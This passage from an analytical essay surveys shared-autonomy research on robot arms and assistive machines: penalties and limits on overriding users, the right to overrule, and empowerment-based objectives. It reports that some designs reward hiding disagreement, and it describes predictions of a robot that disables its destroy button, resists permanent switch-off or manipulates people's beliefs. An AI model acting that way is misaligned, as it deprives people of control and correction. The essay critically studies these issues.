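Three steps of open disagreement reduce the reward by 0.96 points, almost the whole gain from the better bottle, and a fourth step turns the gain into a loss. (These figures ignore the discount on later rewards.) So on a long journey, the robot should head for the right-hand bottle only if the woman is likely to follow soon. If her adaptability, the chance that she switches at each step, is 0.5, she keeps disagreeing for two steps on average. The robot loses 0.64 points but still gains overall. If her adaptability is 0.25, she keeps disagreeing for four steps on average, which loses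 1.28 points, and the robot does better to go left with her. The break-even point is an adaptability of 0.32.

The robot estimates her adaptability by assigning a probability to each of five possible values from 0 to 1. Suppose the values start out equally likely and the arm moves clearly to the right. If she keeps pushing left, the robot's average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one step and to 0.17 after two, so it soon has reason to follow her input. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a gentler first move, in which the robot moves the arm straight ahead and observes whether she changes her input.

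Nikolaidis and his co-authors tested the penalty with 51 people and a real robot arm. After some practice, each person chose which of two bottles to clear first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. The robot always went to the better bottle in one group, followed the person's preference in another, and used the penalty and the estimate of adaptability in the third.

Of the 16 people with this adaptive robot, 12 guided it to the other bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever changed bottles, so the robot's behaviour probably caused most of the switching. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. Their trust did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that followed its user, though a moderate difference could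 easily go undetected in groups this small. Surprise may also account for some of the lower trust in the robot that ignored its user, because the researchers had warned only the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own".

The results also provide little evidence about whether switching was good for anyone. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the extra point existed only in the robot's reward. The experiment shows that a robot can get more than half of its users to give up a choice while keeping their trust fairly high. A robot that was wrong about which bottle was better could presumably do this equally well. The overview by Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues openly states the underlying assumption that a robot with information a person lacks should maximize its own reward, which differs from the person's.

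The penalty is meant to preserve trust, because people who lose trust in a robot may stop using it. It doesn't account for any harm in being overridden. Its size depends on how strongly the robot's recent movements would suggest to the user that it is pursuing the other bottle. An arm that goes straight ahead could be heading for either bottle, so the robot loses only 0.16 points a step, even if it has already settled on the right-hand one. This reward therefore gives the robot an incentive to keep its disagreement hard to notice.

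The penalty also protects her less as the journey goes on. If three steps remain, the robot can disagree all the way to the right-hand bottle, lose 0.96 points in penalties, and still end with a small net gain, even if she never gives way. Similarly, simulated users with an adaptability of 0 sometimes pushed forward at first, and by the time the robot recognized them as stubborn, the arm was so close to the better goal that it carried on.

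A designer can also penalize departures from each joystick command instead of departures from a goal. An earlier version of the method by Javdani and colleagues added the squared difference between the command and the arm's movement to the robot's costs. Suppose the command is u, the movement is a, and the cost of the remaining journey rises by g for each unit of movement. With a weight w on the penalty, the robot minimizes

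g·a + w(a − u)²,

which gives a = u − g/(2w). The arm therefore carries out her command and adds a push of its own, and doubling the weight halves the push. She can cancel it by pushing harder the other way, which she could not do with a robot that had settled on a goal. But someone with weak hands may not be able to push harder.

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, argue that training should penalize a robot only for unnecessary interventions. They object to a method by Tan and colleagues that applies a fixed penalty every time the robot intervenes. By their reasoning, an arm would not be penalized for stopping its gripper from hitting the table.

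### A limit on departing from the command

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the penalty with a limit. Their robot learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, given the situation and the user's current command. It discards the actions that are too poor, and from the rest it picks the one closest to the command. An action a is acceptable if

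Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × (Q(best) − Q(worst)),

where Q is the value of an action and α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's tolerance for poor commands.

Suppose the woman pushes hard left. The robot values that movement at 2, a gentle left at 6, straight ahead at 9 and right at 10. What the arm does then depends on α:

| Tolerance α | Lowest acceptable value | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Moves hard left, as she commands |
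| 0.6 | 5.2 | Moves gently left |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | Goes straight ahead |
| 0 | 10 | Moves right |

This limit has an advantage over the disagreement penalty because it doesn't depend on the units of the reward. If the bottles were worth 110 and 100 points, a penalty of 0.32 would hardly matter. With the limit, multiplying every value in the table by ten wouldn't change the arm's behaviour.

However, the limit depends on the worst movement available to the arm. If the designer added a movement that smashed the gripper into the table, worth −90, the lowest acceptable value at a tolerance of 0.2 would fall from 8.4 to −10, and the arm would move hard left as she asked. If the four original movements were instead worth 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10, a robot with a tolerance of 0.6 would still replace her command, even though the movements differ by at most 0.3 points. At any tolerance below 1, the arm never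 carries out the movement it estimates to be worst, unless all of them are equally good. A person with an unusual reason for wanting that movement can get it by insisting only if her insistence changes the robot's estimate of its value.

Her command can change that estimate because the robot uses the command as evidence. Reddy and colleagues split the reward into a known part, such as a penalty for tilting or going too fast, and a signal the user gives at the end of each attempt to mark success or failure. The robot learns which commands tend to precede success in which situations, so it needs no list of possible goals and no model of the human. It stays close to the user's command for the sake of performance. People steer by watching what their commands do, and if a robot keeps ignoring them, they lose this feedback and their commands get worse.

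Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, the game the same three researchers used in their study of false beliefs about physics. Here the software could not see the landing site. Each person made 30 attempts alone and 30 with the software's help at a tolerance of 0.6, in a version with sturdier landing legs. With help, every participant made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. The software alone crashed less often than the person and software together, but it found the site less often. Participants liked the protection from crashing but found the help somewhat inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too much at the expense of speed.

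The study treated a lack of input as permission. When a player pressed no keys, the tolerance fell to 0 and the software took the action it rated best, so players who wanted the engines to do nothing needed a separate key. A home robot would need something similar, because someone who lets go of the joystick may want help or may want the arm to stay still.

In a smaller test, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing an assigned object. The software did not know which object had been assigned. The drone obeyed the pilots exactly while they pressed keys (a tolerance of 1) and flew itself when they stopped (a tolerance of 0). They typically turned the camera towards the object and then let the software fly to the pad, which they reached consistently with its help but rarely without it. Four people are too few to prove much, but the pilots in this version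 could decide from moment to moment whether to keep control.

*To the Noise and Back* (2023) adjusts the same balance using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The software adds random noise to the user's command and then removes noise with a model trained on expert demonstrations, which pulls the command towards what an expert might do. The designer chooses how much noise to add, from none, which leaves the command unchanged, to the maximum, which replaces it with expert behaviour. The amount of noise also sets a formal bound on how far the result can stray from the command.

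McMahan and colleagues criticize such fixed settings because a person may need much more help at some moments than at others. Their software compares its own action with the person's for every goal she might have, scoring +1 where its action is better and −1 where hers is. It steps in only when the average is 1, meaning its action is better for every goal. If the woman veers left, a correction might help her if she wants the right-hand bottle but hinder her if she wants the left one. The average is then 0, so the software follows her command. If she is about to hit the table, a correction helps whichever bottle she wants, so the software makes it.

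In the Lunar Lander experiment, participants reported more autonomy with this method than with constant assistance or none, and preferred it to both. The method still depends on the designer's list of goals. If the list contains the two bottles but not reading a label, a firmer grip is better for every listed goal, so the arm will change the angle she chose. The comparison also ignores the size of the improvement. The arm will replace her action with one that is only slightly better for every goal, so someone who is competent but a little slower than the software could lose control quite often.

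Some recent systems start from the robot's plan and let the person modify it. *SAPS* (2026) describes one such system, Assistron, which starts with a ready-made robot policy, identifies the phases of a task where that policy needs a person, and incorporates the person's commands into the robot's movements. By contrast, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains software to correct a human pilot's commands and tests it on real tasks that require fine handling. In systems like Assistron, a designer has to decide how far the person may move the robot away from its plan and how far the robot may depart from the person's command.

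### A right to overrule

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, start from the principle that a machine must never prohibit an option. ("Centaur" is their word for a person and a machine that act as one.) At each step, the machine proposes an action and the person sees it. She can let it go ahead or replace it with any other action, but replacing it has a cost c, which represents her own reasons for leaving things to the machine. She overrules when

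value of her best action − value of the proposed action > c.

Both values are as she sees them, biases included. She also assumes that the machine will agree with her from the next step on.

Their main example is a variant of Evans and colleagues' town. A woman likes a vegan restaurant best, then doughnuts, then noodles. She discounts hyperbolically, and she has asked a self-driving car to help her eat healthily. There are three routes:

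| Route | Path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | The shortest way to the vegan restaurant, past a doughnut shop | A vegan meal |
| Red | The same way at first, then into the doughnut shop | A doughnut she later regrets |
| Purple | A detour around the shop, two steps longer | A vegan meal |

In the earlier example, a doughnut is worth 5 and a meal three steps later is worth 8. Whether the person overrules the car depends on the penalty she incurs for doing so. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 5 to her and the meal only 2, so she will stop the car from driving on unless the penalty is at least 3. Five steps earlier, she still intends to have the meal, which is worth 8/9 = 0.89 to her by the direct route and 8/11 = 0.73 by the detour. She will therefore reject the detour only if the penalty is less than 0.16. If the penalty is between 0.16 and 3, the car can take her around the shop, even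 though she would stop it from driving past.

Çelikok and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, which used different rewards and therefore had different thresholds. At a cost of up to 0.2, the woman overruled the car whenever they disagreed, and they ended up on the red route. Between 0.21 and 0.4, she rejected the blue route but accepted the purple one. At higher costs, the car could follow the blue route no matter how steeply she discounted. The car was not given her cost or her discounting at the start. In the middle range, it first proposed the blue route, learned from being overruled, and then switched to the purple one.

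No real person took part. The simulated woman behaved according to exactly the kind of model that the car used to model her, so the car had to estimate only two numbers. A real passenger might notice after a week that the car always avoids the doughnut shop, and stop assuming that, from the next step on, it will agree with her.

It is also debatable whether a car that exploits the cost of overruling respects her choice. She accepts the detour because two extra steps matter little to her, and she did ask for help. If the car explained why it was turning, this would resemble Beth's morning agreement with her wheelchair. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that a machine could show people its predictions, but their simulated car does not. The blue route is more troubling. When the cost of overruling is high, she wants to stop at the shop but stays in the car only because overruling it would be even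 worse for her.

The car cannot distinguish the two cases because she does nothing in both. Çelikok and colleagues point out that a low cost of overruling the car can represent distrust of machines, and a high cost can represent over-reliance on them. But the cost may also come from a badly placed button or a slow joystick, so the rule protects choice only if the designer keeps overruling easy for the person who uses the machine.

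There is some reason to expect designers to make their machines hard to overrule. The idea of attaching a penalty to overruling comes from Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*. In their model, the machine is given the person's mistaken beliefs in advance and commits to a complete policy, which the person sees before responding. In one simulation, a driver overestimates the risk of accidents in the fast lanes of a highway. When the penalty was small, a machine programmed with the wrong assumption that the driver shared its estimate of the risks did worse than the driver's own mistaken plan, because the driver kept taking over and incurring the penalty. As the penalty grew, the results of the machine's policies moved closer to the best possible, because the driver interfered less. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that the machine is right about the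 road, and a company that assumed the same about its own product would have a reason to make overruling difficult.

The right to overrule a machine is valuable when the machine is wrong. In another simulation, Çelikok and colleagues had an agent gather food and maintain a shelter. In one version, the person wrongly believed that diagonal moves often fail, and the agent learned which diagonal moves she would allow. In the other, the agent held the false belief, and it learned from her corrections until it did about as well as she did. A robot with a penalty for disagreeing with the person could still follow its own plan if it expected a large enough gain, even if that expectation was wrong.

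Even so, the protection applies to only one step at a time. If overruling carries a penalty of 0.2, she will let through an action that seems 0.19 worse to her than her own. Because she expects agreement afterwards, she never adds up a series of such losses. Twenty of them would leave her 3.8 points worse off by her own standard.

Sometimes a person and a machine could agree if she saw its evidence, but showing it to her takes too long. In Çelikok and colleagues' example, a rover can test rocks from a distance, but the person believes that its sensor is almost useless. Suppose the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time and she thinks it is right 55 per cent of the time. If a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, one favourable reading raises the machine's estimate that the rock is good to 90 per cent. She would need eleven favourable readings in a row to reach the same estimate. Taking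 that many readings might take longer than driving to every rock, which is what she wanted to do from the start.

### Who should set the weight?

Each design includes a number that someone has to choose. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.32. Reddy and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.6 to suit the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player, although their method also lets users set it. In their simulations, the best tolerance was about 0.5 for pilots who reacted slowly or pressed wrong keys. It was 0 for a pilot who only steered towards the landing site and ignored gravity, so performance was best when that pilot's commands served only as information.

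People also differ in how much they care about performance. *SAPS* cites a study by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred keeping control to getting the best results. Giving everyone's own choice the highest possible weight would be no better. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* mentions an expert user of a robotic arm who said it could take up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth. An engineer can't determine from task scores whether doing this unaided is worth that much time, so the user should decide.

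A robot could try to learn from a person's behaviour how much weight to give her choices, but people who give way easily would then get less say, whether or not they wanted less. It could also ask her for a number, but few people know how a tolerance of 0.6 would affect the robot's behaviour. She may find it easier to choose *when* the robot helps. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), clinicians used a robot with several levels of assistance to steer instruments through model blood vessels. More robot autonomy did not consistently improve their performance or their acceptance of the system. They particularly valued a mode in which they chose which sections the robot would handle. They often gave the robot control near the beginning and took it back for critical steps or when the robot did badly.

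Whatever the initial setting, a person must be able to change how much weight the robot gives her choices, and the robot must follow that instruction regardless of the current weight. Otherwise, a robot that gives her choices little weight may ignore her when she tells it to give them more, because it predicts that the task would go better under the old setting.

### A price or a constraint

A fixed penalty for overriding someone won't stop a robot if the gain from doing so is large enough. At 0.32 points a step, the penalty for ten steps of disagreement is 3.2 points. If the right-hand bottle were worth 14 points instead of 11, the arm would head there against the woman's wishes for the whole journey. Under a constraint that allows at most three steps of disagreement, the robot has to stop overriding her after three, however much it values that bottle. For a single task, a designer can usually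 choose a penalty and a limit that produce much the same behaviour, but the results differ when the stakes rise or the robot overestimates them.

A disagreement penalty and a constraint also differ in how they treat violations over time. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as constraints on what one may do and treating the minimizing of violations as a goal. A disagreement penalty is a goal of this kind. It would let a robot override the woman for two steps tonight, at a penalty of 0.64, if that avoided ten steps of disagreement tomorrow. If she has a right to choose her own bottle, and that right is a constraint, the robot can't justify violating it tonight by the violations it will avoid later.

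People often trade control for convenience, as when they take a taxi or, like the drone pilots, let go of the controls. In these cases the person decides what her control is worth and can usually take it back. A robot that accepts a 0.96-point penalty for ignoring her joystick makes that trade for her, at a rate she never agreed to. In Enoch's terms, she uses her sovereignty when she delegates but loses it when the robot overrides her, even if the resulting movement is the same.

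Strict constraints against overriding a person are hard to apply when the robot is uncertain what she wants. It can only estimate the probability that a leftward push means she wants the left bottle and not that her hand slipped, so almost any help risks overriding her. A robot that must never take that risk can't even smooth out a wobble. Ranking deference strictly above the task, as Nayebi proposes for an off switch, would cause the same problem if the ranking covered every movement of the arm. The designer could allow help above some level of confidence, but choosing between 90 and 99 per cent means weighing the harm of overriding her against the value of the help, which the constraint was supposed to prevent.

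The most defensible arrangement probably uses both a penalty and a firm limit on the robot's actions. While the robot is still working out what a person wants, it has to weigh the possibilities, and a penalty can make it more cautious about acting against her apparent choice. Once she has made her choice clear and knows about the risk, the robot no longer needs to weigh them, and her choice should limit what it may do, at least where nobody else could get hurt. Of the three designs, the right to overrule comes closest to this, as long as using it is almost no burden to her.

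## Can a robot protect a person's power to choose without knowing their goals?

The right to overrule a robot does little for a person if the robot has already put the other options out of reach. If a robot arm knocks over the left bottle while reaching for the right one, a user who wanted the left bottle can't get it by objecting. Some researchers therefore design robots to keep many outcomes within a person's reach instead of guessing which one the person wants. These robots protect *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person can bring about, whatever their goals are.

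*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot that guesses goals wrongly guesses door B and opens only that door. A robot that maximizes empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

### Measuring influence in bits

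Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in at one end and the later state of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E(s) = the maximum, over all p(A), of H(S) − H(S | A)

The present situation is s, A is a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, and S is the state at the end. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning what the person does, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference measures how much the person's actions determine the outcome. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(A) over action sequences, so the measure depends on what the person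 could do rather than what they usually do.

If a robot arm always fetches whichever of four bottles its user points to, she has 2 bits of empowerment. With two bottles she has 1 bit, which falls to 0.53 bits if the arm fetches the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If the arm fetches the right-hand bottle no matter where she points, she has 0 bits, even if that is the bottle she wanted.

### Assistance without goal inference

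Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to a robot's ordinary reward. They first tried this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person who was trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. In 100 trials with the person starting at the centre, the methods compared as follows:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
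|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but people took almost twice as long to reach the goal as they did with an assistant that had a short, correct list of goals.

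Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with a software copilot that had no information about the landing site's location. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the software instead simulated ten random continuations from the lander's current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts when the copilot's reward included a bonus for this variation, and in 17 per cent without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher on average, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

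Players said that the copilot steadied the craft but left them with somewhat less sideways control. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because a lander can still go almost anywhere until it lands. The substitute also ignores whose commands move the lander. The study is therefore good evidence for rewarding a copilot that keeps a machine controllable, but weaker evidence that this reward protects a person's own influence over the machine.

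Random simulations also work badly in larger settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognize which later states tend to follow which actions. They used these networks to estimate *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions affect later states given how that person actually behaves. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all of them. Because this minimum applies to an average over every reward a person might have, it guarantees little for a woman who wants one particular bottle.

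In the grid with two blocks, this method and AvE ended up with similar rewards. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together, with a simulated cook that imitated human play:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random movement |
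|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Random movement did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third, so reward inference was not hard to beat here. No real people took part. The assistant's behaviour in the ring-shaped kitchen is still interesting for autonomy because it followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. An assistant optimising only for speed might have filled the second pot instead.

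*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that write computer code. The assistant adds the longest continuation that a language model rates as predictable enough, then stops. It writes the routine parts, where the programmer's choice would make little difference, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. A robot arm that worked this way would move its gripper across the empty part of the table and stop where the routes to the two bottles separate. This method needs no list of goals, but the assistant still has to predict what the person would do next.

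### Counting the goals a person could attain

Influence is not always useful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose controls that affect many things nobody cares about instead of controls that would let the person attain every goal they might have. For example, letting a woman park the gripper at any of a thousand angles gives her about 10 bits of empowerment, while letting her fetch either of two bottles gives her 1. Reversing her joystick without telling her would not lower her empowerment, because the outcome would still depend entirely on her push.

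Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. For every goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, including their errors, and gives slightly less credit for goals that take longer to attain. The person's power in bits is

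I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person has.

This example sets ζ to 2 and leaves out the discount for delay and any goals already met. Someone who could attain any of four goals 80 per cent of the time has log₂(4 × 0.64), or 1.36 bits, while someone who could attain either of two goals 95 per cent of the time has log₂(2 × 0.9025), or 0.85 bits. The robot should therefore offer the four goals, unless the longer list confuses the person so much that their success rate falls below about 67 per cent. If the failures come from the person's own slips, Klyubin's measure gives 2 bits and 1 bit, because it is calculated as if people use their options without error.

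The power ζ makes reliable options count for more. With ζ at 1, two goals that a person can attain for certain count the same as four goals with a 50 per cent chance each. With ζ at 2, the first set is worth 1 bit and the second 0. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives the formula from axioms, one of which is that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. It also gives a reason for setting ζ to 2. At that value, a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, while a person who gets one of the k at random, whatever they do, has minus log₂ k bits. Someone whose outcome is fixed in advance has 0 bits, exactly halfway between the two.

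Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors show that high power in Heitzig and Potham's sense guarantees a certain amount of empowerment in Klyubin's sense, but not the reverse. In their simulations of random one-step situations, the two scores were correlated, but the same situation scored highest on both only about half the time. They don't claim that any of these measures alone would be a safe objective for a robot.

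### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham ran only one experiment, reported in their 2025 paper, with a simulated person in a small grid. A locked door separated the person from part of the grid, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They worked out some of their other predictions mathematically in toy cases, and the rest are conjectures.

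One toy case concerns confirmation. A person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts only after the person has given an order and confirmed it a set number of times, and it starts again if any answer disagrees. Each step of delay takes 1 per cent off the value of success:

| Confirmations | Chance that the robot ends up doing the wrong thing | Chance of success, discounted for delay |
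|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.891 |
| One | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. In the 2025 version it asks twice, because Heitzig and Potham did not discount the time spent on the final, successful round. The robot has more reason to ask when an action is irreversible, because the person also loses the ability to change their mind. A robot that maximized Klyubin's measure would have no reason to ask, because that measure does not account for people's mistakes.

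This robot would also be better for the coffee drinkers who got tea from Milli and colleagues' best robot. Always bringing tea gives a person 0 bits of power to choose, since they can't get coffee by asking for it. Obeying a person who orders the right drink 73 per cent of the time gives them 0.10 bits. Asking them to confirm the order once gives them 0.63 bits (ignoring the delay), so the robot asks, then brings what they ordered.

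But 0.10 bits is very little, and if the person's accuracy fell below about 71 per cent, obeying would give them less than 0 bits. The robot would then score higher by always bringing the same drink. Heitzig and Potham note a similar result for a robot with two unlabelled buttons. The person can only guess which button does what, so the robot scores higher by ignoring the buttons and picking a task itself. A woman with erratic joystick control could lose her choice in this way while her measured power went up. The robot would usually gain more by asking her aloud or giving her better controls, but if it could do neither, its objective would favour deciding for her.

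Labelling the buttons solves the problem in the toy case. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot helping a perfectly rational person can't do better than committing in advance to a fixed way of responding, because people can plan better when they know what the robot will do. This would rule out many surprise overrides. But a household robot could never explain its whole policy, so it would have to choose which commitments to make.

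The robot would also limit the number of options. Suppose someone picks from a menu by the noisily rational formula, with the wanted item worth 1 and the others 0. If ζ is 2, the robot would offer about e^(1/β) − 1 items. For a β of 0.5 that is six items, and the person would pick the one they wanted only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent if there were two items. Many people would surely prefer a shorter menu than the robot's.

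Some of the predictions amount to paternalism. The 2025 paper describes a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person has many other options and the robot gives weight to the distant future, it provides the pill only if the chance that they will take it at any step is below roughly one in a million. The later paper lists the general prediction about means of self-harm as not formally analysed. Few people would object to withholding such a pill, but the same reasoning applies to Emma's beer. If drinking shortens her life, it reduces what she can do later, and the robot gives no special weight to her wish to enjoy her remaining years.

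A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because it counts its own permanent loss as a loss of power for the person it helps. If someone like María didn't want a robot in her home at all, it could still refuse to let her switch it off for good, because she would be less capable without it.

The least welcome prediction is that the robot may give people false expectations about each other. In the toy case, two people each choose whether to cooperate, and their chances of attaining their goals are as follows:

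| | Second person cooperates | Second person does not |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3/4 each | 1/3 for the first, 1 for the second |
| First person does not | 1 for the first, 1/3 for the second | 1/6 each |

If each person expects the other not to cooperate, each does better by cooperating, because that raises their expected chance of success from 1/6 to 1/3. Both then succeed three quarters of the time. If their expectations are correct, one cooperates and the other doesn't, so one of them succeeds only a third of the time. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra weight to whoever has less power, so the robot scores higher by making each person expect the other not to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any difference between what people expect of each other and what the robot predicts they will do. They also say it isn't clear whether such effects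 are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power.

I think they are undesirable. Both people end up more likely to get what they want, but the robot has led each of them to act on a false belief. This violates Raz's requirement that a person be free from manipulation, no matter how many options they have.

### Other people in the room

A robot can also expand one person's options by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 random layouts of a small grid with movable boxes. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than one that acted at random. One assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

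Assistants that inferred the user's goal did more harm, reducing the bystander's empowerment in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. Assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because their calculations allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

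Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Somebody also has to decide how much each person counts. Heitzig and Potham choose weights that strongly protect whoever has the least power. With the setting in their 2025 paper, if two people have one yes-or-no choice each, no gain to one of them can make up for taking away the other's choice.

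### Options and self-government

Myers and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants a robot that makes it harder for people to have children. Many of the things people care about most, such as a marriage or a career, close off alternatives. A robot that ignores people's goals therefore favors some goals over others, because it resists any goal that rules out many others. Beth's request that her wheelchair refuse to take her to the doughnut shop raises the same problem. She governs herself partly by giving up an option that a robot maximizing Klyubin's measure would try to keep open.

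Heitzig and Potham accept that their measure will almost certainly miss important aspects of power, which is one reason their robot favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one. They also suggest using power as a constraint. The robot would help its user in some other way, such as by learning her goals, but could not take actions it expected to reduce people's power in the long run. This seems a better use of the measure, since the robot would no longer try to give her options she had no interest in. The constraint would need an exception for choices people make themselves, or the robot would still refuse to help with commitments like Beth's.

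Another objection is that someone has to write the list of possible goals. Suppose a designer lists the left bottle once but lists the right-hand bottle three times, for three different grips. The robot will then work harder to keep the right-hand bottle within reach, although the person may not care about the grip. Heitzig and Potham reply by treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The designer still decides how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this choice could also go wrong.

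The robot also needs a model of the woman. It doesn't need to know her actual goal, but it does need to know how she would act for each goal she might have. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a robot can't infer this from behaviour alone.

A robot that ignores a person's goals may help less. In Du and colleagues' results, goal inference was faster whenever the list of goals was short and correct, and they propose combining the two approaches. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the robot watches.

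Suppose the arm can wait near the left bottle or in the middle. If it waits on the left, the woman would succeed in getting the left bottle 99 per cent of the time and the right one 60 per cent. If it waits in the middle, she would get either one 85 per cent of the time. With equal weights on the two bottles and ζ at 2, the middle is better. If the robot estimates that she is nine times as likely to want the left bottle as the right, it waits on the left. This helps her more on most evenings, but makes the right bottle harder to get when she wants it. A robot that relies more on what she usually wants therefore does less to protect her power to choose something else.

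## What do people want and feel when a robot takes part of the control?

Heitzig and Potham's robot can calculate a woman's power to choose without asking her anything. Whether she feels in control of the arm, and how much control she wants, are questions for experiments with people. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people grasp objects with a real robot arm that mixed their joystick commands with its own. The arm moved in the direction

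α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command),

so the person steered alone when α was 0 and the robot steered alone when α was 1. The joystick still set the speed, and the arm moved only while the person was using it.

In the first part of the study, participants reached for a small can in five pairs of attempts without knowing α. After each pair, they used a five-point scale to rate four statements about the second attempt, such as that the arm moved as if obeying their will. Ratings on all four fell as the robot's share rose. Based on the paper's test statistics, the level of help accounted for 43 to 65 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings, a very large effect.

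Ratings fell mostly between α values of 0.25 and 0.75, and did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. This may be partly because the middle steps in α can turn the arm more than the outer ones. Suppose the woman pushes left while the robot would go straight ahead at the same speed. An α of 0.25 turns the arm 18 degrees away from her command, 0.5 turns it 45 degrees, 0.75 turns it 72 and 1 turns it 90.

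More help also shortened the arm's path. Across all attempts, longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency (a correlation of 0.52), and Collier and colleagues see a possible trade-off between performance and sense of agency. But their robot always had the correct goal object and headed straight for it, so giving the robot a larger share of control would almost certainly shorten the path. The correlation also pools all five levels of help, so it may only reflect α's effect on both path length and sense of agency. In some attempts with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person's average agency rating was still above neutral.

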